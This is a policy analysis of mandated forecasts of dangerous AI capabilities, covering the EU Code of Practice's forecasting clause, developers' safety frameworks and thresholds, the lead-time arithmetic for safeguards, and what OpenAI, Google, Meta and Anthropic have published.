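# Required Forecasts of Dangerous AI Capabilities and the Incentives They Create

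## What is a capability forecast, and why would a regulator want one?

A capability forecast is a dated estimate of when an AI developer's models will become able to do a specified dangerous thing, such as helping a person with little training to make a biological weapon. Developers can make such estimates for their own planning. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025), an overview of company policies, says that Anthropic's methods include informal predictions of whether a model would cross a danger level before the next round of tests. The EU now asks for more formal estimates through the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter agree to estimate when they will have a model that exceeds the highest level of risk their existing models have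 reached, and to put the estimate in a document called a safety framework.

### Frameworks, thresholds and determinations

A safety framework is a developer's statement of which dangerous capabilities it watches for and what it will do when a model has them. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published the first one in September 2023. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, reports in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) that sixteen companies agreed at the Seoul AI summit in May 2024 to write one, four more joined later, and twelve developers had published theirs by December 2025. California's Senate Bill 53 requires large developers to publish one.

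Nine of the twelve frameworks contain capability thresholds, which *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines as capabilities, fixed in advance, that call for additional safety measures. OpenAI puts its "High" threshold for biology and chemistry at the point where a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats, compared with the tools of 2021. Google DeepMind calls these thresholds "Critical Capability Levels", and the EU Code calls them "systemic risk tiers". The Code requires a company's tiers to be measurable and at least one to lie beyond what the model can already do, so there is always a next tier to forecast. AIGI (2025), an AI governance group at Oxford, argued that fixing the levels beforehand forces people to decide how much risk they will accept.

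Each threshold comes with safeguards. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template for an imaginary developer, has a tier for cyberattacks that begins when a model succeeds half the time at hacking challenges that take a typical expert eight hours. Before releasing such a model, the developer must check the identity of users who want its advanced hacking abilities, monitor for misuse and train the model to refuse harmful requests. Before even developing it, the developer needs security good enough to stop most attackers from stealing the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. The developer therefore can't wait for the model's test results before putting that security in place.

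A determination is the formal decision that a model has or has not crossed a threshold. Typically a developer tests the model, tries hard to draw out its full ability, compares the results with the threshold, adds a margin for error, and has someone sign off on the decision. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's own experts draft a risk report that covers whether its models have crossed any threshold, and the chief executive and a "Responsible Scaling Officer" make the final decision on whether the assessment is adequate.

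Deciding whether a model has crossed a threshold takes a good deal of judgement. In February 2026 Anthropic (2026) determined that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but conceded that ruling this out took assessments "more subjective than we would like". For three models in 2025 (Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think), the developers took the precaution of treating a biological threshold as possibly reached and added the safeguards. Outsiders can also disagree with a determination. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) accepted that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but judged it plausible that the models had already crossed an early warning threshold. So a forecast about a threshold is partly a forecast of a judgement, and the forecaster will usually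 be the one making it.

### Forecasts, evaluations, targets and commitments

A capability forecast is easily confused with an evaluation, which measures what a model can do now. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), published by the Frontier Model Forum, the large developers' industry body, describes one such evaluation. Novices work through a simulation of the core steps of a biological attack, with and without a model's help, and the evaluators measure how much the help raises their success rate. A forecast concerns a model that does not exist yet, so the forecaster cannot run such a test and has to extrapolate.

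A target is what a developer is trying to achieve. In February 2026 Anthropic set itself the goal of becoming, by 1 January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own safeguards as all the outside participants in its reward scheme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company had "moderate confidence" of success and finished on 6 October 2026. The "moderate confidence" was a vague forecast, but the January date was a target. Finishing almost three months early is poor evidence of skill at prediction, because the company could finish sooner by working harder.

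A commitment is a promise. Anthropic describes its roadmap goals as "not hard commitments", but elsewhere in the same policy it promises to maintain or improve its existing protections against the use of its models for chemical and biological weapons. It would break that promise if the protections lapsed.

Dates for capabilities are harder to classify than these examples suggest, because the developer influences them by deciding how much computing power to buy and which skills to train. "We expect to pass this threshold in 2028" can be part prediction and part product plan. Still, a developer that misses a forecast may have been unlucky. If a regulator treats the miss like a broken promise, the developer has a reason to name only dates it is sure of meeting.

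### The argument from lead time

Forecasts are necessary because safeguards can take time to build. If developers could put them in place overnight, they could test each new model and act on the result. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), the risks in these frameworks "may take significant resources and lead-time to address". Lead time here is the time it takes to build the safeguards a threshold calls for.

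Without a predicted date for a dangerous ability, a developer can test for a weaker "precursor" ability and start work on safeguards when a model shows it, hoping that the gap between the two is long enough. This gap is sometimes called a safety buffer. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) explains that a buffer can fail because the precursor may appear at the same time as the dangerous ability, or the dangerous ability may appear without it. Anyone who relies on a buffer is therefore making an unwritten forecast that models will not cross the gap before the safeguards are ready. Anthropic had trouble establishing a buffer under its first policy, which called for a sixfold buffer in the scale of training. In October 2024 it reported that its evaluations in one domain had not been designed to establish that buffer, that its techniques could not give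 "confident buffer predictions", and that it had relied on observation and rough guesses instead. It added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

A numerical probability can help a developer decide when to start work on a safeguard. Suppose a security upgrade takes 12 months, and the developer estimates a 10% chance of passing the threshold within that time. The developer can start today or wait a month. If the threshold comes before the upgrade is finished, waiting makes the upgrade another month late. Otherwise, waiting saves a month in which finished safeguards would have stood idle. Because the second outcome is nine times as likely, waiting is better only if a month late does less than nine times as much harm as a month early. If the chance were 50%, waiting would be better only if being late did less harm than being early, which is hard to believe of a safeguard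 against the theft of a dangerous model.

The same reasoning gives a general rule. Write E for the cost of each month that the safeguards are early and L for the cost of each month that they are late. The developer should aim to be ready on the date by which

P(threshold passed) = E / (E + L)

and should start 12 months before that date. If lateness costs nine times as much as earliness, the right side is 1/10, and the safeguards should be ready by the date at which the chance of having passed the threshold reaches 10%.

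To turn this into starting dates, we need the forecast to give a probability for each month. The simplest assumption is that the chance of passing in any month, if it hasn't happened already, is constant, which gives the following dates.

| Cost of a month late, compared with a month early | Start the upgrade, if the chance within 12 months is 10% | Start the upgrade, if the chance within 12 months is 50% |
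|---|---|---|
| The same | In about 5½ years | Today |
| 9 times as much | Today | About 10 months ago |
| 99 times as much | About 11 months ago | Almost 12 months ago |

A date in the past means the upgrade is overdue, so the developer should start at once and expect to withhold or restrict the model until the work is done. The assumption of a constant monthly chance is crude, since capabilities tend to arrive in jumps with new models. I would not rely on the exact dates in the table, though the pattern is more robust.

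The forecast makes the biggest practical difference in the upper rows. It hardly matters in the bottom row, which limits the case for forecasts. If being late is bad enough, the upgrade should be under way whichever number the forecast gives, and arguing about the date is a distraction.

A developer could do this calculation in private. A regulator wants to see the forecast so that it can compare what the company expects with what the company has prepared. If a developer reports a 50% chance within a year and has not begun a year-long upgrade, both sides can see that the upgrade may not be ready in time. Governments also need time to prepare. Under METR's template, the developer discloses its models' ability to do AI research to officials and the public so that society can prepare.

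### What a reader can check

A forecast can be a single date, a range or a probability distribution. A single date, such as March 2028, is easy to check, because a reader can later count how many months off it was. But two developers could both name March 2028 when one is confident to within a month and the other only to within three years. The date alone doesn't give the chance of passing the threshold in the next 12 months, which is the number needed for the upgrade decision.

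If a developer forecasts a range of dates, such as mid-2027 to the end of 2029, a reader can later check whether the capability arrived within it. This is a fair test only if the developer also states how likely the range is to contain the true date. Otherwise, the developer can make the range too wide to be wrong. Even a stated probability of 80% doesn't show how much of the remaining 20% falls before the range begins, when safeguards would not be ready.

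A probability distribution supplies the missing information. On METR's blank form, the developer enters the chance of exceeding its current tier within a certain number of months, then the dates by which it thinks the chance will have reached 10%, 50% and 90%. A reader who thinks being late with safeguards is nine times as bad as being early can take the 10% date as the deadline, and a reader who weighs the two differently can pick another point. A forecast can also use a unit other than time. In METR's *Pre-Frontier Safety Framework*, another template, the developer forecasts how much training compute its models would need to exceed the thresholds. To convert that to a date, a reader would also have to know how fast the company plans to scale up.

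Probabilities also make it possible to check a forecaster's calibration, which is how closely the stated probabilities match how often the events happen. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives events a 10% chance, about one in ten of them happens. This check is slow because it requires many forecasts. A single 10% event that happens does not show that the forecaster is poorly calibrated, and even with ten independent forecasts of 10%, a perfectly calibrated forecaster will see three or more of the events happen about 7% of the time. A developer that issues one forecast a year for each of four risks needs two and a half years to produce ten, and those forecasts will not be independent, because one strong model can pass several thresholds at once.

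### Who pays for a wrong date

If a developer's forecast date is too late, its model reaches the threshold before the safeguards are ready. The developer must then either hold the model back, losing sales and ground to competitors, or go ahead and expose other people to harm from the model's theft or misuse. How developers would choose is less certain than it once looked. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause when safeguards fall short, arguing that a company that stops alone falls behind less careful ones. Williams and Freund largely accepted that reasoning in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a commentary for the research organisation GovAI, but thought the change made the company more likely to deploy models with unacceptable risks.

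A forecast date that is too early wastes money and engineers' time. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) mentions "premature investment in safeguards" and delayed protection as the errors that good thresholds help to avoid. Developers waste the most, but officials and outside defenders also waste some preparing for something that does not come, and they may take the next warning less seriously.

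The developer and the public can therefore belong in different rows of the table. A company that counts only its own losses may consider starting late about as bad as starting early, while the people exposed to a stolen model would consider starting late far worse. Even if they agreed on the forecast, they could disagree by years about when to start.

A forecast that a regulator reads has consequences for the company that writes it. If the company forecasts an early date, the regulator may ask why its safeguards are not further along. Williams and Freund report that one of Anthropic's own reasons for rewriting its policy was a similar incentive not to declare that it had crossed a threshold, because crossing one would trigger very costly safeguards or even a pause. A forecast is easier to distort than a finding that a model has crossed a threshold, because there is no model yet to test. Once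 developers must publish or file these dates, they may shade them towards whatever causes the least trouble, or start managing the date itself, as Goodhart's law would suggest (a measure becomes less reliable once people are rewarded for its value). Even with a forecast for every risk, the regulator would then know less than before about what developers believe.

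## What do the rules require developers to predict?

The EU's forecasting requirement is a single clause of about eighty words, Measure 1.1(2)(c), in the safety and security chapter that the European Commission published on 10 July 2025. It applies to every company that signs the chapter (a "signatory"). The main reader of the forecasts is the AI Office, the Commission body that oversees the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models. Under the clause, each company makes most of the choices that determine how informative its forecast will be.

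### The clause, phrase by phrase

A signatory must provide a forecast "for each systemic risk" for which it has defined tiers. Systemic risks are, roughly, large-scale harms that arise from the abilities of the most advanced models. Every signatory must make at least four forecasts, because it must define tiers for four of these risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and the manipulation of large populations or powerful decision-makers. If a company identifies another risk that tiers don't suit, it can use a different test of acceptability and doesn't have to provide a forecast for that risk.

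The first draft of the Code listed automated AI research as a separate risk. The final text doesn't include it among the four risks, but lists it as one of the abilities that can give rise to systemic risks. A company has to forecast this ability only if it bases a tier on it. The August 2025 version of METR's template includes such a tier, for loss of control. A model reaches that tier when it succeeds half the time at machine learning projects that take experts eight hours or more, or when it more than doubles the speed of researchers' work.

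The company must estimate when it can "reasonably foresee" having the more dangerous model. The Code does not define this phrase. It could mean the date by which the company thinks the event is more likely than not, or the earliest date that a careful company would take seriously. The developer in the previous section has a 10% chance of passing a threshold within 12 months and a constant monthly chance after that. Its cumulative chance reaches 10% after one year, but takes more than six and a half years to reach 50%. Either date could fit the phrase. Under the Code's recitals, which guide its interpretation, signatories should read every measure in light of the aim of assessing and reducing risk. That favours the earlier date, but a company could still argue for the later one.

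The company forecasts when it "will have" such a model, whether or not it sells it. Frameworks cover models that a company is developing or using as well as those on the market, so the date should be when the model exists inside the company, which can be months before release. The forecast also covers only the company's own models, so a developer behind its rivals could honestly forecast 2029 for an ability that anyone can already buy from another company.

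The forecast concerns a model that "exceeds the highest systemic risk tier already reached" by any of the company's existing models. This limits the forecast to the next tier up and assumes that the tiers for each risk are ordered, which they may not be. METR's template has separate loss-of-control tiers for automating AI research and for sabotaging the developer's own work. If a model had reached one and not the other, it would be unclear which tier was the highest. The company also writes the tiers. At least one must lie beyond its current model, but the Code sets no limit on how far beyond, so a company can make the forecast easy by setting its next tier far above that model.

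Estimates "may consist of time ranges or probability distributions". The word "may" makes both optional, so a single date seems to comply, as does a range with no stated probability of containing the right answer. Companies may also draw on surveys and forecasts that they produce together, and the AI Office has its own plans for pooled forecasts. A pooled forecast could estimate when the leading developers will reach some ability, but each company would still have to work out where it stands relative to the leaders and translate the result into its own tiers.

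On content, the clause firmly requires only that companies justify their estimates and state the assumptions and uncertainties behind them. This may be the most useful part of the clause, because the AI Office can examine a company's reasons without waiting years to see whether its estimate was right. For instance, if a company estimates a date by assuming that its computing power will double each year, officials can ask whether it has ordered more chips than that growth would require.

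### What happens to the forecast after that

The forecast appears in the same document as a description of the safeguards that each tier would need. An official can therefore compare the two, as the argument from lead time requires. But companies don't have to state how long the safeguards would take to build, so the official would have to ask or guess.

A company must approve its framework internally within four weeks of notifying the Commission that it has a model covered by these rules, and at least two weeks before putting the model on the market. It must then send the AI Office an unredacted copy within five business days. After release, the company must reassess the framework at least every 12 months, and sooner if it has reason to think the framework is no longer adequate. In each reassessment, it must consider how it expects to develop and use its models over the next 12 months. Each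 update includes a date, a version number and an explanation of what changed and why. Over several years, the AI Office should therefore accumulate a series of dated forecasts from each company.

Signatories also give the AI Office a shorter-term forecast. Before releasing a model, they send it a Model Report, which describes in broad terms how they intend to develop the model over the next six months and how future models may differ in their capabilities. They must normally update the report every six months for their most capable models. Officials can compare the report with the company's framework. The two would seem inconsistent if, for example, the company put the next cyber tier three years away in its framework but predicted large gains in hacking ability within months in its report.

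The clause requiring the forecast attaches no consequences to it, but the forecast can matter under Measure 4.2. That measure requires a company to act if a model's risks are unacceptable or if it is reasonably foreseeable that they soon will be. The company might have to restrict the model or add safeguards before going further. Passing a tier does not make a risk unacceptable if the right safeguards are in place. But if a company forecasts an early date and has no safeguards ready, its forecast is some evidence that it must act.

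The public may never see the date by which a company expects a much stronger model. Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks, and lets them remove sensitive commercial information, which arguably includes this date. The measure lists some things that the published summary of a Model Report must include, but has no such list for frameworks.

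Under one of the recitals, what signatories tell the AI Office about future developments and business activities "will be understood as subject to change". A forecast is therefore not a promise, which gives companies one less reason to name only safe dates. A company can also cite the recital when officials ask why its estimate moved by two years, though it must still explain the change in its update.

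### Who is bound, and how firmly

The Code is a voluntary way to meet duties that the EU's AI Act makes compulsory for providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The experts who chaired the drafting wrote the chapter for about 5 to 15 companies. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, published a web edition of the text, *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025). In an accompanying statement, the chairs warned that hundreds of models could pass the computing threshold within a few years and asked the Commission to keep the duties focused on the most advanced ones.

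By August 2025, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral had signed the Code. xAI signed only the safety chapter, which contains the forecasting clause, and Meta refused to sign.

Signing gives a company a simpler way to show that it complies with the Act. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ* (2025), the AI Office focuses on whether signatories follow the Code, while companies that don't sign must show compliance another way and can expect more requests for information. A signatory can withdraw at any time, and updates to the Code don't bind it without its consent.

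The Act does not mention capability forecasts. Its article on these models requires companies to evaluate them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. Meta therefore has no explicit duty to predict anything. But the Commission expects companies outside the Code to explain how their measures satisfy the Act, for instance by comparing them with the Code's. Meta may still feel some pressure to forecast, because that comparison would reveal a missing forecast.

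The Act's obligations for these companies began on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not fine them until 2 August 2026. A fine can reach 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For models already on the market before August 2025, companies have until August 2027 to comply.

The Code has no penalties, so any fine would be for breaking the Act, and a company probably could not be fined for an honest forecast that turned out to be wrong. A dishonest forecast is riskier, because the Act allows fines for giving the Commission incorrect or misleading information. But to show that a forecast was dishonest, officials would probably need internal documents that predicted a different date.

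### California and New York

Neither of the two main American state laws on advanced AI contains a similar duty. California's SB 53 lists ten topics that a large developer's published framework must cover, including thresholds for catastrophic risk, safeguards, the use of outside assessors and security. None requires the developer to estimate when a model will pass a threshold. Developers must also send the state regular summaries of their assessments of risk from internal use of models, but these needn't include dates either. METR revised its template in November 2025 to cover SB 53 as well as the EU Code. Footnotes tie the template's passages on safeguards, release decisions and outside review to clauses of the California law, but there is no such footnote in its section on timelines.

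New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, likewise requires written safety policies and prompt reporting of serious incidents, but it does not require a forecast.

California's SB 53 could still affect a developer that chooses to publish a forecast. The law forbids developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, with an exception for statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. That exception should protect an honest forecast, but a cautious lawyer might point out that a company can avoid having to defend a date by not publishing one.

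### How the clause changed in drafting

Independent experts appointed by the AI Office wrote four versions of the Code over eight months. Every version included forecasting, but what companies had to forecast, and how carefully, changed each time.

| Version | What a company had to forecast | Standard of effort | Related duties |
|---|---|---|---|
| First draft, November 2024 | When a model would trigger its risk indicators | Best effort | None specific to forecasts |
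| Second draft, December 2024 | When a model would reach each tier not yet reached | Best effort | State uncertainty; describe milestones on the way |
| Third draft, March 2025 | When a model would first have the capabilities behind each tier that depends on them | Best efforts and state-of-the-art methods; numbers where possible | Give reasons, assumptions and uncertainty; refine and validate estimates over time |
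| Final text, July 2025 | When a model will exceed the highest tier already reached | None stated for the estimate itself | Give reasons, assumptions and uncertainty; keep the framework up to date |

The most ambitious feature of the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), by Oliver, Peukert, Samwald and colleagues, was its milestones, which are not in the final clause. Companies would have described the changes in measurable indicators they expected before a model reached each tier. Forecasts of rare events take years to check, and milestones would have given readers something to check sooner. If a company expected a certain score on a hacking test a year before reaching its cyber tier, a reader could notice when a model reached that score and ask whether the company had changed its forecast date for the tier.

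The same draft proposed a performance indicator for forecasting, namely the percentage of unreached tiers for which a company had given an estimate, with a target of 100%. The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), by the same group, dropped all such indicators. The drafters described several of those for model evaluations as "vulnerable to specification gaming", meaning that companies could satisfy the letter of the measure while defeating its purpose. They gave no separate reason for dropping the forecasting indicator, but it had the same weakness, because a company could have reached 100% with worthless estimates.

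The third draft also limited the forecasts to capabilities, because respondents had said that outcomes such as widespread economic damage are harder to predict. A company could then avoid the forecast by defining a tier by the harm done rather than by what the model can do. The final text prevents this by requiring all tiers to be defined at least partly in terms of capabilities. I think this is the main way in which the final version is stricter.

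It is looser in most other respects. Companies need to forecast only the next tier, not every higher one. The clause no longer requires best efforts and state-of-the-art methods, though elsewhere the framework as a whole must still be state-of-the-art, and companies must still use best efforts to gather information relevant to their timelines once a model is on the market. Companies may still use numbers in their forecasts, but the clause no longer states a preference for them.

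The third draft also required companies to ensure their estimates were "refined and validated over time", for example by comparing them with historical trends or other estimates. The final text still requires refinement, through the duty to keep the framework up to date, but it dropped the validation requirement. Even the third draft did not explicitly require companies to compare old forecasts with what happened, although a regulator could reasonably have read it that way.

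The final text also drops a short-range forecast that was tied directly to action. Under the third draft, a company training a model would have assessed at preset milestones, such as each two- to fourfold increase in computing power, whether the model could foreseeably reach, before the next milestone, a tier for which the company lacked adequate safeguards. If so, the company would have had to have those safeguards ready first. The final text keeps lighter tests at points the company chooses and the general duty to act on risks that will soon be unacceptable.

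In the third draft, the drafters also dropped the second draft's requirement that tiers follow a "fixed and comparable scale across Signatories" where possible. They removed it because it conflicted with letting each company define its own tiers. As a result, if one company forecasts its next cyber tier for 2027 and another for 2029, a reader can't tell from the dates alone which company expects the more dangerous model sooner.

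### What a full answer might look like

METR's template is the most developed public attempt to turn the clause into a form. An early version, *Safety and Security Framework* (2025), followed the third draft of the Code. Later versions follow the final text and include a section called "Estimated timelines to higher tiers", which the developer completes for each risk. The developer enters a probability and the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, then gives a justification, the underlying assumptions and the sources of uncertainty.

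To see what this adds, compare two invented answers for cyberattacks. Both could come from the same company with the same beliefs.

| | A brief answer | METR's form, filled in |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate | Between 2028 and 2031 | 25% within 12 months |
| Distribution | None | 10th percentile: 6 months; 50th: 20 months; 90th: 48 months |
| Justification | Past trends in our test results | The trend used, the tests behind it and how well they match real attacks |
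| Assumptions | Progress continues at a similar rate | Planned computing power and the amount of training on hacking tasks |
| Uncertainty | The field is moving quickly | Which assumption matters most, and how far the dates move if it fails |

Suppose the company needs 12 months to upgrade its security, and being late is nine times as bad as being early. By the rule in the previous section, the upgrade should be ready by the 10th percentile, six months from now, so the company should have started six months ago. The brief answer omits this and even suggests that the company has a year or more left. Yet it contains an estimate, a reason, an assumption and an uncertainty, and it is hard to find a phrase in Measure 1.1(2)(c) that it plainly violates.

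The fuller form also lets a reader catch some mistakes before the outcome is known. If the company had put the chance within 12 months at 25% and the 50th percentile at ten months, the two figures would contradict each other.

METR does not present its template as the official interpretation, and warns that it may not fully comply with the Code. METR asks for percentiles in the template, which the clause does not require, but includes no field for the company's previous forecast or its outcome.

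### What the clause lacks

The Code has no procedure for judging whether a forecast came true. In practice, that judgment will have to rest on the company's own determination that a model has reached a tier, and the company can revise the tier's definition in the meantime. If it does, the old forecast may never be settled, because it relied on a definition no longer in use. The company has to explain the change in its update, but it doesn't have to say what the old forecast would have implied under the new definition.

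The Code also does not score forecasts for accuracy, require companies to compare earlier forecasts with outcomes, or penalize them for being wrong. The closest provision is Measure 4.1, which requires companies to leave a safety margin when they judge whether a risk is acceptable. One of the uncertainties they may take into account is the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". This refers to assessments of risk rather than forecasts of dates, and the Code gives it only as an example. But a company that had repeatedly reached tiers earlier than it expected would struggle to justify keeping the same margin.

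The rules do not penalize companies for wrong forecasts, which is defensible. An event given a 10% chance will sometimes happen, and punishing the company each time would change how it forecasts without making it better informed. The rules also do not require forecasts to be compared with outcomes. This is harder to defend, since the comparison would take little effort and need not involve punishment.

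The AI Office could make the comparison itself. It receives every version of every signatory's framework, unredacted, and could keep a table of what each company predicted and when it says it reached each tier. But the Office may not have enough staff to do this. When the Commission published the Code, the chairs used their statement in the Future of Life Institute's edition to recommend expanding the AI Office's safety unit to 100 staff. They also complained that it was "nobody's job" at the Office to follow developments at the frontier of AI and think about what they meant for its work, and asked for a dedicated foresight unit to do it.

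## What have developers published so far?

The public safety frameworks of OpenAI, Google and Meta contain no dated forecast of when a model will pass a threshold. OpenAI and Google must give the AI Office such forecasts because they signed the Code's safety chapter, but Meta does not have to. The frameworks define dangerous levels of capability and describe tests that should warn the companies when a model gets close.

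Another developer may have published a date. Amazon, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral and xAI also signed the chapter, and each must have a framework. The xAI framework listed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Risk Analysis and Evaluation* (2025) is dated 20 August 2025, six weeks after the Commission published the Code.

### Three frameworks without dates

OpenAI has published two overlapping documents. Its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) is the company's own safety policy and defines levels of dangerous capability called High and Critical. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* explains how the company meets its legal duties in California and the EU. Google and Meta issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026, Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*.

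| Document | Signed the safety chapter? | Dated forecast? | What the company uses to look ahead | If there were a date, could an outsider check it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Frontier Governance Framework, May 2026 | Yes | None | Tests before release, and a record of foreseeable conditions that would make a model's risk unacceptable | Hardly, because OpenAI decides by overall judgement |
| Google, Frontier Safety Framework 3.1, 17 April 2026 | Yes | None | "Alert thresholds" just below each critical level | Hardly, because the misuse levels depend on expected harm |
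| Meta, Advanced AI Scaling Framework 2, 7 April 2026 | No | None | Comparison with similar models, and test scores that trigger closer study | In part, because some of the triggers are numerical |

OpenAI makes a "holistic judgment based on the totality of available evidence" to decide whether a model has reached a tier. Google's critical level for biological and similar weapons depends on whether a model helps attackers enough to cause "additional expected harm at severe scale", which nobody can observe directly. Google does not promise to tell the public when a model reaches a critical level. It aims to inform the appropriate government authorities if the model also poses a serious risk that the company has not dealt with.

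OpenAI's document is less complete than the template by METR (2025). It defines tiers for three of the Code's four risks and explains how the company judges whether a risk is acceptable, but it describes safeguards only in general terms and gives no estimates. OpenAI publishes no tiers for the fourth risk, harmful manipulation, so there is nothing to forecast for it. The company says its approach to this risk is still exploratory and that monitoring after release may be a better defence than testing beforehand.

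### Unpublished or never made?

OpenAI calls its governance framework the "publicly available summary" of the one it maintains for the Code. The Code lets signatories keep most of a framework from the public, so the missing dates may be in the version the AI Office receives. The public document is also consistent with OpenAI having filed a range too wide to be useful, or no dates at all.

Forecasts are harder to find when developers write separate documents for regulators. Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework. It sets tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats, and for the risks of sabotage and loss of control. Anthropic said the framework would serve for SB 53 "and other regulatory requirements", while its better-known Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary.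 A forecast written to satisfy the Code would therefore belong in the compliance framework or in an unpublished version of it. Someone who searched only the Responsible Scaling Policy could wrongly conclude that Anthropic had made no forecasts.

### Google's alert thresholds

Google comes closest to a forecast with its alert thresholds, which it sets "marginally earlier" than its critical levels. Google fully assesses a new model's dangerous capabilities before its first public release, and repeats the assessment for a later version only if that version has improved enough to undermine the original case for the model's safety. If a model crosses an alert threshold, a later one could cross the critical level before the next full assessment. When a model crosses an alert threshold, Google studies how close it is to the critical level and draws up a response plan.

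Choosing an alert threshold requires predicting how much models will improve between assessments. Suppose that a score of 80% on some test corresponds to the critical level, and that Google sets the alert at 60%. The alert gives advance warning only if no model gains more than 20 points between full assessments. If a model went from 55% to 85%, it would trigger the alert only after it had passed the critical level.

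An outsider can't check this prediction, because the framework doesn't give the scores that trigger alerts, and the prediction runs until the next assessment, which has no fixed date. Google may also adjust the alerts if progress is so fast that its safety buffer is no longer adequate. But if a model triggers an alert and Google judges it still far from the critical level, Google may simply update the threshold. That can be the right decision, since the test may have been too easy. But a company that wanted to delay expensive safeguards would do the same, and the public couldn't tell which reason was behind the change.

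Alerts also leave little time to prepare safeguards that take a long time to develop. Google says it applies some safeguards before a model reaches a critical level, "where appropriate". It also says it may choose the specific measures only when a model reaches that level, because it can't always anticipate what will suit models beyond the current frontier. That uncertainty is reasonable, but it makes an early forecast more valuable, because developers need time to design the safeguards as well as build them.

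### Meta's checkpoints

For each new model, Meta writes down the capabilities it anticipates and picks a "reference class" of comparable models from Meta and other companies. It then tracks whether the new model performs as expected. This is a kind of forecasting, but for a model already in development. Meta promises to publish the comparison models' results on its tests in a report around the time of release. It doesn't promise to publish its expectations in advance, so readers can't tell how often they were right.

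Meta's numerical triggers are more informative. In cybersecurity, a model counts as provisionally high-risk if it solves at least 75% of the simple hacking challenges in any category when it has ten tries at each. This is a low bar. If the challenges were equally hard and the tries independent, a model with success rate p on a single try would reach it when

1 − (1 − p)^10 = 0.75

which gives p of about 13%. A model can therefore set off the trigger while still failing most of the time, and Meta then tests it on harder and more realistic attacks. Researchers could run similar tests on a released model, because Meta's examples of simple challenges include a public benchmark.

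Meta also gives one threshold that outsiders could check using public benchmark scores. It proposes to describe AI progress as "substantially accelerating from historical rates" if models max out new benchmarks within six months of the benchmarks' release. This would have to happen in several fields, such as mathematics and science, and for at least two recent benchmarks in each field within 18 months. Meta doesn't give a probability that this will happen by the end of 2027, though anyone could make that forecast.

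Meta's framework appears to contain no forecast. The closest thing to an explanation is its remark that experts disagree considerably about how and when capabilities will develop. That disagreement is a reason to forecast a wide range, which the Code would allow. Meta does promise to review its framework in light of its plans for the next 12 months, much as the Code requires of signatories.

### Anthropic's scaling buffer

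Anthropic has tried harder than most developers to build prediction into its rules, and has found it difficult. Its 2023 policy included a buffer, so that a model that passed its safety tests should still be below the danger level after a sixfold increase in the scale of training. To design such a test, the company has to know how much more capable the larger model would be.

An invented example shows why this is hard. Suppose the danger level is solving half of a set of tasks, and today's model solves 20%. A sixfold increase is about 2.6 doublings. If each doubling adds 8 percentage points, the larger model will solve about 41% of the tasks and stay below the danger level. If each doubling adds 12 points, it will solve about 51% and cross it. The company therefore needs a fairly precise estimate of the gain per doubling, and it also has to be right that the danger begins when a model can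 solve half the tasks.

In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that its techniques could not support confident predictions of this kind, but it judged the risk to be minimal because capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale. Its new policy, version 2.0, took account of the problem and lengthened the interval between tests from three months to six, after Anthropic had finished one round three days late. The company said the delay had improved the tests and that it wanted to avoid rushing them.

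Version 2.1 followed in March 2025 with minor changes. By then, Anthropic had replaced the buffer with a commitment to run a full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had assessed, or when six months of improvements in fine-tuning and similar methods had built up. (Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computing power.) The assessment had to show that the model was unlikely to reach a threshold unless widely available methods of improving it made surprising advances.

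The assessment also included "informal forecasts" of how far such methods might improve and how the model would do on the same tasks at the next round of testing. Anthropic said it would try to improve these forecasts "so that they can be relied upon for risk judgments", which implies that they were not yet good enough. But they would have been easy to score, because the tasks stayed the same and the results were due at the next round. If Anthropic had published the forecasts with probabilities, outsiders would have had the start of a track record within a year.

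The new policy relied more on the burden of proof than on prediction. If Anthropic could not show that a model was far enough below a threshold, it would treat the model as having passed it. In 2025 it added safeguards to Claude Opus 4 on this basis. The rule handles uncertainty about the present model well but provides no lead time. Anthropic partly avoided this problem by planning the safeguards early. It published an outline of them in October 2024, about seven months before applying them, but did not say when it expected to need them.

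### OpenAI's advance warnings

OpenAI has given the public some warning that a threshold was near. In June 2025 it said that coming models might reach its High level in biology, and in December 2025 it said the same about cybersecurity. Neither warning included a date or a probability. In August 2026 it warned that Astra, a model it already had, might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity.

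| Level | Warning | What OpenAI decided | Time between |
|---|---|---|---|
| High, biology | June 2025: coming models might reach it | July 2025: treated ChatGPT Agent as High, as a precaution | About 1 month |
| High, cybersecurity | December 2025: coming models might reach it | February 2026: released the first model it treated as High | About 2 months |
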